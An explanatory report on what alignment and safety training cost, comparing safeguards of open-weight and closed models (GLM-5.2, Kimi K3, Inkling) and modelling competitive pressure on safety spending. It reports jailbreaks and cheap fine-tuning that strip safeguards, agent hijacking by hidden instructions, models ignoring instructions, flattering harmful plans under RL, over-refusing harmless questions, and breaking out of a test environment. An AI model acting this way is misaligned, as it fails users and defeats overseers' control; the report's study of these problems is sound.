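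Plaut used ToolEmu, a collection of 144 such tasks in which a language model simulates the tools and their results. Evaluator models gave each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. All 19 open-weight models tested did poorly on safety, mostly because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Developers had already given at least some of them safety training, but it evidently did not carry over from conversation to tool use.

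To produce training data, 27 models attempted every task, for a total of 3,888 attempts. Plaut then used pairs of better and worse attempts for DPO with LoRA. Generating the attempts needn't take much compute. A 32-billion-parameter model writing all of them at the maximum length of 8,000 tokens would need about 6 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above, excluding the simulated tools and the evaluators. To compare settings, Plaut trained 480 versions of four models. Testing each version on 72 tasks means about 35,000 more attempts, roughly nine times as many as the training data required.

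Simulated tools keep this cheap. Training an agent on real software requires an environment in which that software runs, and the training chips may sit idle while it does. The budgets described so far don't show what such training costs. Olmo 3's accounts divide the hours by training stage, and DeepSeek gives a single figure for all of V3.2's post-training, so neither shows how much of the work on agents, if any, went to safety.

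Plaut's results also suggest that more training of the same kind would not be enough. Across all settings, models became less helpful as they became safer, and one score accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. Training on both scores at once produced another compromise between safety and helpfulness. Yet the data contained attempts that did well on both, typically by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. Online RL or a method designed for several goals might find that strategy, though it would take more compute, but Plaut tested only DPO.

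### Whether the training lasts

A low price is less of a bargain if the next round of training removes the effect. Plaut measured this by training models for safety first and helpfulness second, and calculating

( safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only ) / ( safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only )

Plaut found that, on average, 84% of the gain from safety training survived later helpfulness training. For example, if helpfulness training alone gives a score of 1 and safety training alone gives 2, the two in sequence would give 1.84. Earlier studies of chat models had found safety much more fragile, and in some of them a small number of hostile examples was enough to remove it. One reason for the difference may be that DPO holds a model close to its reference model, which in Plaut's second round was the safety-trained version.

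Experiments with ordinary task training also suggest that such an anchor is useful. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four aligned models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or code and tracked 15 aspects of their behaviour, from refusals to attitudes towards shutdown. SFT shifted the scores by 5.0 points on average and RLVR by 1.5. SFT improved scores as often as it worsened them, so the shifts reflect a loss of control over the model's behaviour more than a steady decline. Much of the drift came early in training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

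A team that can afford only SFT to teach its model a task is more likely to disturb the model's existing alignment, a risk not reflected in the lower compute cost. But Elcock and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to SFT to keep the model close to the original. On the two models they tested this way, a strong penalty cut the average shift from 4.7 points to 2.3. The penalty requires a forward pass through a frozen copy of the original model, which raises the operations per token from 6N to 8N. This one-third increase in compute is small compared with the increase from switching to RL.

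RL preserves alignment only if its rewards are sound. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train 11 chat models to please simulated users, half of whom wanted to hear that a harmful plan was a good idea or that their political views were right. Larger models gave in less in a therapy setting, but more when they acted as a general assistant and had to infer from a user's style what that user wanted to hear. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would go wrong.

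A developer therefore cannot rely on safety training done once and has to test the model again after each later stage, under conditions like those in which it will train and work. For refusals, both the test and the repair are cheap. Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents survived further harmless training but did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful examples, so developers who change pretraining still need to test.

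Refusing openly harmful requests is the only safety property that almost any team can afford, at $3 to $30 for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training a model to refuse them without turning away harmless users or losing reasoning ability takes little more chip time, but it requires repeated trials and good tests. Making the reasoning itself safe has so far required RL and a capable grader. Values that hold in unfamiliar situations may depend on choices made by whoever pretrained the base model, and no amount of spending on fine-tuning is known to replace those choices. Plaut's experiments produced no working method for training agents that are both careful and useful, so there is no price to compare yet.

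## GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Inkling: do weaker safeguards follow from smaller budgets?

Teaching a model to refuse openly harmful requests costs so little that any company that can pretrain a large model can afford it. If such a company releases a model with weak safeguards, a small budget is unlikely to be the whole reason. Three open-weight models from the summer of 2026 help test this claim: GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, and Inkling from the US start-up Thinking Machines Lab. All three developers are much smaller than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

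### What GLM-5.2 refuses

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

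GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results in CAISI's tests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks where it had to develop an attack on a software flaw step by step, without any openly malicious framing. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the US models.

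GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document to make an agent work for them. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the US models.

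The comparison with US models mixes two kinds of safeguard, alignment training and the filters that developers run around a model. CAISI tested the US models as the public gets them, including any filters. It ran the Chinese models without filters, as someone who downloads them normally would. This comparison is right for judging what a malicious user could obtain, but it exaggerates the difference in alignment training. DeepSeek's own filter made R1 much safer, so filters could account for much of the gap on biology. They cannot explain why GLM-5.2 did better than other Chinese models, because CAISI ran all of those without filters.

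A lag in capability does not seem to explain the gap either. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If safeguards lagged by the same amount, GLM-5.2 should have blocked about as many biology questions as US models of similar ability. But it answered far more of them than the US models in CAISI's safeguard tests, which included Opus 4.6.

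The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, refusing none of the tasks on offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology. Both results may be right. If the model mainly reacts to openly stated bad intentions, its refusal rate will depend heavily on how testers word their requests.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

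Moonshot, another Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the model together before its weights were public. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software or to break into a simulated company network.

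Kimi K3 was better at these tasks than GLM-5.2, reaching step 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated break-in on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. Greater ability did not bring better safeguards, at least for this kind of task. But the assessment is preliminary and covers only cybersecurity. It also doesn't compare safeguards with those of US models, because the evaluators had switched off the US models' filters to measure their full ability.

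Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, gives some idea of how the company used its compute. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave access only to selected security partners.

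Those two weeks evidently achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so their choice of tests deserves some caution. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Ignoring instructions is a failure of alignment even when the user means no harm.

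### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion per token. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access in stages and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports each time, because nobody can undo a release. Early stages could include monitored access to a model on the company's servers, fine-tuning on those servers, and access for vetted defenders. This would give defenders time to prepare, although each time access widens, more people also get a chance to misuse the model.

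Thinking Machines' own staff tested Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small for dangerous knowledge, compliance with harmful requests, and consistent behaviour across text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and weapons, and Apollo Research for signs of scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the models to find out what they could do in the worst case.

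Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights on July 15, 2026, the day it announced the model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing, and the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives a release date of July 30. That delay was about as long as Z.ai's for GLM-5.3. The companies differed more in what they tested and published than in how long they waited.

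Thinking Machines decided to release the weights because its models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release, since a malicious user can already choose another model. But the standard becomes looser whenever somebody releases a more capable model with weak safeguards. After GLM-5.3, for instance, a developer could release a more dangerous model than Inkling and still meet it.

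### Nine models on the same tests

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with eight other models on two safety tests. FORTRESS has one part with disguised requests for dangerous help and another with harmless questions that a cautious model might refuse. StrongREJECT contains harmful requests.

| Model | Developer | FORTRESS, dangerous | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
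|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
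| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

*Higher is better in every column. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models are closed, and the others are open-weight.*

On StrongREJECT, every model scores between 98.0% and 99.8%, with Google's model scoring lowest. *A Safety Report* (2026), which tested other recent models, also found that most did well on similar tests. We would expect these results if every developer could afford basic refusals.

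The models differ much more on the disguised requests. The three closed models average 81% and the six open-weight ones 64%, which fits the idea that richer developers build better safeguards. But the open-weight models range from 36% to 78%, and four of them score higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek, which runs large-scale RL, scores lowest. Moonshot's score rose by 11.5 points from one version of Kimi K2 to the next.

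Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in Inkling's final training phase. Inkling still scores 24 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on disguised requests. A developer can evidently train on data from another company's model without ending up with the same safeguards.

A high score on dangerous requests can also come with a low score on harmless ones. Claude Fable 5 does best on the dangerous requests but fails on almost half of the harmless questions. If both parts of FORTRESS count equally, GPT-5.6 Sol comes first with 90%, Inkling second with 87% and Claude Fable 5 second to last with 76%. A reader concerned mainly with catastrophic misuse would give the dangerous requests more weight. Thinking Machines chose and ran the comparison itself, and the closed models' scores may reflect outside filters as well as training.

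### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a broader but rougher comparison. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Answered the survey |
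|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

*The highest possible score is 4.3. The text of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but a C+ requires 2.3 on its scale.*

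xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is the clearest exception to the idea that compute buys safety. It built one of the largest AI data centres in the world, yet it received a failing grade and ranked below two Chinese companies. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also criticised its response to risk, since no procedure connects the results of its dangerous-capability tests to decisions about release. Another F went to Mistral, a French company with far less compute.

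The overall scores follow compute to some extent. The five US companies, which broadly have the most compute, average 1.78, while the other four average 0.64. The gap is much smaller in the current harms category, where converting the letter grades to numbers gives averages of roughly 1.5 and 1.0. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received better grades in that category than Meta.

Current harms is the only area that includes benchmark tests of the models, which account for 4 of the 37 indicators the reviewers considered. The overall score is an average of the six areas, so the tests can make up at most a sixth of it. Most of the other indicators concern policies, governance and disclosure, such as whether a company has published a safety framework or protects whistleblowers. Current harms also covers privacy, military use and past incidents, so even that grade doesn't measure alignment alone.

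The five companies that answered the institute's survey received the five highest overall scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers more practices to give credit for. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and did not grade Moonshot or Thinking Machines.

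### Rival explanations

A shortage of compute could still matter for the harder parts of safety training. Anthropic has far more compute than Z.ai, and careful behaviour on long tasks is much harder to teach than a refusal. Yet Z.ai had already built environments for GLM-5.3 to practise finding software flaws, and could have reused them at little extra cost to train the model to refuse suspicious work. Teaching basic refusals costs even less. If it cost $30,000 for a model of this size, a thousand times the highest price for a small model, that would be less than 0.02% of what Z.ai spent on research compute in the first half of 2025.

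Staff may be a tighter limit than compute. Developers need people to decide which biology questions are too dangerous to answer, write examples on both sides of that line and look for ways around the resulting safeguards. Thinking Machines brought in four outside organisations for part of this work. The index's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for having dedicated safety teams. But a company can also lack safety staff by choice, as xAI probably does, since it could afford to hire them.

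Regulation may help explain which requests a model refuses. Chinese rules require security assessments before deployment and set refusal requirements, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. According to the index, however, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses the most extreme risks from advanced AI. A Chinese developer therefore has a legal reason to teach some refusals but less reason to teach careful judgement about biology or long cybersecurity tasks. That fits GLM-5.2's results, although nobody has shown that the law caused them. Stricter rules also do not guarantee better practice. Mistral has the lowest score even though it is based in the European Union, which the institute calls a leader in AI safety regulation.

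Customers sometimes want fewer refusals. Axios reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach because safeguards had stopped leading US models from helping. Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, so refusing every task that involves attacking software would make the model less useful to the customers Z.ai wants. Hijacking harms customers, so they do want protection from it. GLM-5.2 did relatively well on hijacking and worst on long tasks where the safeguard would have denied the user help. Commercial incentives predict this pattern better than a shortage of compute does.

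Limited disclosure makes differences in safeguards harder to see. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated only four as low or controllable risk, but it anonymised most of the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell which companies did well, and developers get little public credit for good results.

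These cases are too few and too similar to separate the effect of budget from other explanations. The three companies with the best grades are all rich, American and inclined to keep their most capable models closed, and any of those traits could account for their lead. A better test would include a rich developer that releases its weights and a poor one that doesn't. Nvidia comes close to the first, and its Nemotron model scores about the same as Inkling on disguised requests. None of the companies here is a poor developer that keeps its weights closed. The available budget figures also cover all research or all post-training rather than safety alone, so even a strong link between compute and safety would not show that spending on safety made the difference.

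### The return on safeguards that users can remove

Releasing a model's weights limits what a developer gets for its safety spending. A company that keeps its weights can monitor use, block accounts, improve its filters after an attack and withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Someone who downloads the model can leave out any filter that comes with it.

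People who download an open-weight model can also undo its safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) states that enough fine-tuning can remove any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Only one person has to pay this, because others can download the altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

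Releasing a model's weights can lower the return on refusal training. Suppose the training would stop 100 attempts at misuse if the developer kept the weights private. If the people behind 70 of those attempts would switch to an altered copy, the same training, at the same cost, stops only 30 after an open release. The attempts it still stops may also be the less serious ones, because the people most determined to cause harm are the most likely to switch.

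This argument applies only to safeguards that restrict the user. Someone who runs a company's email through an agent has no reason to remove the agent's resistance to hijacking, and most people want a model that follows instructions, admits uncertainty and checks before deleting files. Training for these traits remains useful after an open release. Refusals still help because many people, including children and people in a crisis, will use the unmodified model. Alignment training is the only protection that comes with every copy of an open-weight model, so there is a case for its developer to spend more on that training than a company that can rely on filters does.

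Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is a safeguard that is harder to remove, because the model never learns the material and a malicious user has to supply the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. For a base model like the larger Olmo 3, 1% would be about $22,000. The method also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best for whole scientific fields and does little to make refusals last. Its value for cybersecurity is uncertain because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer may discover only at the end of pretraining that its filter failed, and would then have to pay for the whole run again.

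Hedlin (2026), who supports open-weight models, accepts in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that money is part of the problem, since some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because they give their main product away. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety. Because payment would depend on meeting the standards, developers would have a reason to spend on safeguards as well as more money to do it. An unconditional grant of compute would add resources without adding that reason, and xAI's grade suggests that this might achieve little.

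## OpenAI's compute pledge and the incentives to spend on alignment

Hedlin's plan to pay developers for meeting safety standards assumes that even developers with money need a reason to spend it on safety. OpenAI's best-known safety promise tests that assumption. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

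The 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's schedule for providing it was unclear. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team's work said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% at first and most of the rest in the final year.

Suppose OpenAI's compute doubled every year. If the first year's total is 1, the four years add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. Setting aside 20% of the original compute in each of the four years would use 0.8, or 5.3% of the total. Setting aside 5% of the original compute each year would use 0.2, or 1.3% of the total. OpenAI could thus have kept its promise by using 1.3% of its compute over the four years, though many people understood the promise to mean 20%.

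By May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start, which would mean that conflict was not the only cause.

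In a U.S. Senate letter (2024), lawmakers asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. NDTV reports that the company said it would, and that Altman described the promise as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". His description is broader than the original pledge, which was for superintelligence alignment. OpenAI had described the superintelligence team's work as additional to its existing safety work on models like ChatGPT. But it also said in the announcement that many teams would contribute, so it never promised the whole amount to one team.

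The reporting therefore shows that the Superalignment team did not get the compute, but it does not establish that OpenAI has broken the promise as written, because the four years run until July 2027. Still, OpenAI refused requests from the team it created for this purpose, which is hard to reconcile with a serious attempt to keep the promise. OpenAI had not set yearly amounts, defined which work qualified or named an outside auditor, so nobody could hold it to the figure.

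### Research compute and product compute

The pledge was for research, which is a different expense from aligning one product. OpenAI could earn back the cost of training InstructGPT by selling a better model, but research on controlling future systems may not improve any product for years. OpenAI also planned to share the results and help make other companies' models safe, so its competitors would benefit without paying. The chips used for this research could instead serve customers or train the next model.

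In August 2026 OpenAI took on another kind of safety expense, a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about a fifth to the compute used by the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. The figure happens to match the 2023 pledge, but the overhead varies with the amount of work monitored and does not measure how much OpenAI spends on alignment research.

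### Leike's three alignment taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike divides the extra cost of an aligned model into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax.

The performance tax is any loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. Leike converts it into compute by asking how much more the aligned model must spend on each answer to make up the loss. If it has to write two answers every time and pick the better one, known as best-of-2, the tax is 100%. In general, if a model needs n answers on a share f of its tasks, the tax is

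f · (n − 1)

because it would have written one answer anyway. Leike puts the tax for best-of-4 on 10% of tasks at 40%, but by this rule it is 30%. Neither figure includes the compute for scoring the answers.

The development tax covers staff, software, human feedback and training compute. Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. SFT and PPO together used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, so if the guess is right, most of the money went on people, data and trial runs. Leike adds that most of this cost does not depend on the model's size, although developers of larger models can justify spending more.

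The time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before release. Collecting examples, training a reward model, running RL and testing the result must happen largely in sequence. The process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but later took about three because OpenAI could reuse data and code. Leike warns against expecting the delay to keep shrinking, since more capable models will eventually need new techniques. For example, people struggle to judge answers to very hard tasks, so developers will need AI systems to help.

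### Fixed costs and costs per query

A development tax is mostly a fixed cost, while a performance tax is a cost per query, so they affect large and small developers very differently. Suppose answering a query costs 1 cent, and one developer answers 10 billion queries a year while another answers 50 million.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of answering queries | $100 million | $500,000 |
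| Fixed alignment cost of $1 million | adds 1% | adds 200% |
| Extra compute of 20% per query | adds 20% | adds 20% |

*All amounts are illustrative.*

The fixed cost adds a hundredth of a cent to each of the large developer's queries and 2 cents to each of the small developer's. This difference underlies the claim that expensive alignment concentrates safety in large companies. Published recipes weaken this effect by lowering the fixed cost. If the small developer could repeat the post-training of Olmo 3's Instruct version for $14,000, the fixed cost would add less than 3%.

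A cost per query has no such bias, but a large developer can avoid it more easily. Suppose both developers use best-of-2, and $1 million of training would teach the model to give equally good answers on the first attempt. The training pays for itself after 100 million queries, which the large developer serves in less than four days and the small one in two years. Large developers can therefore afford to turn running costs into training costs, as Meta did with rejection sampling, while a small one may be better off continuing to pay the extra cost on each query.

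### A race between two developers

A developer that can afford alignment may still choose not to pay for it. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Leike argues that customers can switch easily between models, so a company whose prices are 10% higher because of alignment could lose many of them over time. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely used, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

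Economists and others have built formal models of this pressure. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites several, including one by Armstrong and colleagues from 2016. A simple model of this type has two developers with equal compute. Each spends a share s on safety and the rest on capability, and its result is

(1 − s) + luck

where luck is equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ. The developer with the better result wins the whole market. Its model is safe with probability s, and if it is unsafe, neither developer earns anything.

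If both choose the same s, each wins half the time and can expect a payoff of s/2. Now suppose one of them raises its safety share by a small amount x. Its model is more likely to be safe if it wins, but its chance of winning falls by about x/μ. The expected payoff becomes

(s + x) · ( 1/2 − x/μ )

For small x, the gain is x/2 and the loss is s·x/μ. They are equal when

s = μ/2

and at that point neither developer can do better by changing its share alone.

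If μ is 1, both developers spend half their compute on safety. If μ is 0.2, so that luck matters much less than spending, both spend 10%, and the winner's model is unsafe 90% of the time. Each developer then has an expected payoff of 0.05. If both spent 50%, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.25. But if only one developer raised its share to 50%, it would always lose, because luck could not make up for the extra 40% of its compute that it spent on safety. With n developers, the share each spends on safety falls to μ/n, or 5% for four developers when μ is 0.2.

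In this model, if both budgets double and the effect of luck stays the same, developers spend the same amount on safety and put all the extra compute into capability. More efficient methods do make models safer, even when competition determines how much developers spend. If a new method produces twice as much safety from the same compute, developers still spend 10% on safety, but the winner's model is safe 20% of the time instead of 10%.

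These results depend on strong assumptions. In the real market, several companies compete, so a slightly worse product loses only some of its customers. Companies also adjust to what their competitors do, while the developers in the model choose once. Finally, the model assumes that safety spending has commercial value only in preventing a failure, which is often wrong.

### When alignment pays for itself

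Customers usually want an aligned model. Leike notes that a base model is hard to use because it isn't trained to help, and that alignment can raise scores on some standard tests, which makes the performance tax negative. OpenAI's contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 with about 135 times as many parameters, so alignment saved far more compute per answer than it added. That comparison leaves out refusals of legitimate requests, which could add a separate tax.

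The race model can include this benefit. Suppose a unit of compute spent on safety improves the product b times as much as a unit spent on capability. The share that each of the two developers spends becomes

s = μ / ( 2(1 − b) )

up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 0.2, developers spend 10% when b is zero and 20% when b is one half. The value of b is high for following instructions or resisting hijacking, which customers notice. It is negative when refusals put off paying customers, and close to zero for research that helps competitors as much as the company that pays for it. OpenAI's record fits this pattern. It paid for InstructGPT, which customers liked, and kept the Superalignment team short of chips.

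In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also raise safety standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is real. He gives recruitment as an example. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in that practice. This mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits or customers can see, but it is less likely to work for compute budgets, which companies rarely publish.

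### What laboratories spend

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI systems used about 12% of the company's research and development compute that week.

The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research compute, not of all its compute. According to Gan, one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took that share of Anthropic's compute, safety would have used about 4% of the total. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, although a budget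 also includes salaries. The 6% also covers only a single week, which may be unrepresentative because one large training run can change the proportions.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. The race model predicts this, since each developer spends less on safety than it would if the others were bound to spend more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a similar position in the company's stock market listing documents. On this reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, which a company might well do when addressing investors, whatever it intends.

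OpenAI has recently given up training time for safety, as well as compute. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped RL on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI acted after its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and after it could not rule out that a new model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. A breach like the one at Hugging Face gives a company new commercial and legal reasons to spend on safety, so the pause is not strong evidence that competition allows such spending in ordinary times.

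Commitments made in advance have lasted less well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near specified danger thresholds. This finding comes from the reviewers of the *AI Safety Index*, several of whom are outspoken about the risks of advanced AI, but anyone can check it by comparing the companies' published policies with earlier versions.

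### Mandatory testing and speed limits

According to LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. Developers and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. Mandatory testing and spending floors belong to the first approach because they bind competitors at the same time. Shared compute and research grants mainly belong to the second.

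In November 2026 Amodei proposed that US legislation for frontier AI should include five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors
- a slower pace of frontier development

The speed limit would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause and says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily.

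In the race model, a rule of this kind lets a developer be careful without losing its place if its competitors have to follow it too. Required testing does this only if a bad result can delay or stop a release. Otherwise a company can pay for the tests, publish the results and carry on as before. A mandatory wait works more directly because it removes part of the reward for rushing.

The proposal is weaker against competitors outside US law. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in 2026. A delay of 60 to 90 days could use up half to three-quarters of that lead if open-weight developers did not also wait. Amodei's earlier plan therefore included continued controls on chip exports and coordination with China on safety.

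### Spending floors

A spending floor requires every developer to spend a minimum share of its compute or budget on safety. In the race model with μ at 0.2, a floor would raise safety spending from 10% to one third without changing either developer's chance of winning, if the floor were set at one third. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project that sets minimum compute shares for safety research and for serving customers.

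The source of the extra safety compute also matters. Gan models a single laboratory that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and a regulator that limits both the loss of service and the delay. Taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Cutting capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also delays the benefits of better models and prolongs the period of danger at each capability level. In one scenario, moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research.

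These percentages follow from assumed risks and do not estimate real ones. The more useful result is that safety knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. A company that leaves most of its safety spending to the fourth year, as one reading of OpenAI's pledge allowed, therefore loses much of the benefit.

Any minimum for safety compute requires a definition of what counts. The same GRPO run can teach a model both mathematics and refusals, and a company short of its target could relabel work on instruction following as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload in GPU-hours, classify it as capability work or not, and publish the totals. In its example, a slowdown cuts the share of compute for capability research from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to customers.

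They argue that this basic method would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error that small would still allow auditors to detect a fall from 66% to 20%. If the error is in percentage points, though, it is as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported. Auditors could therefore enforce a cap on capability research more reliably than a small minimum for safety research.

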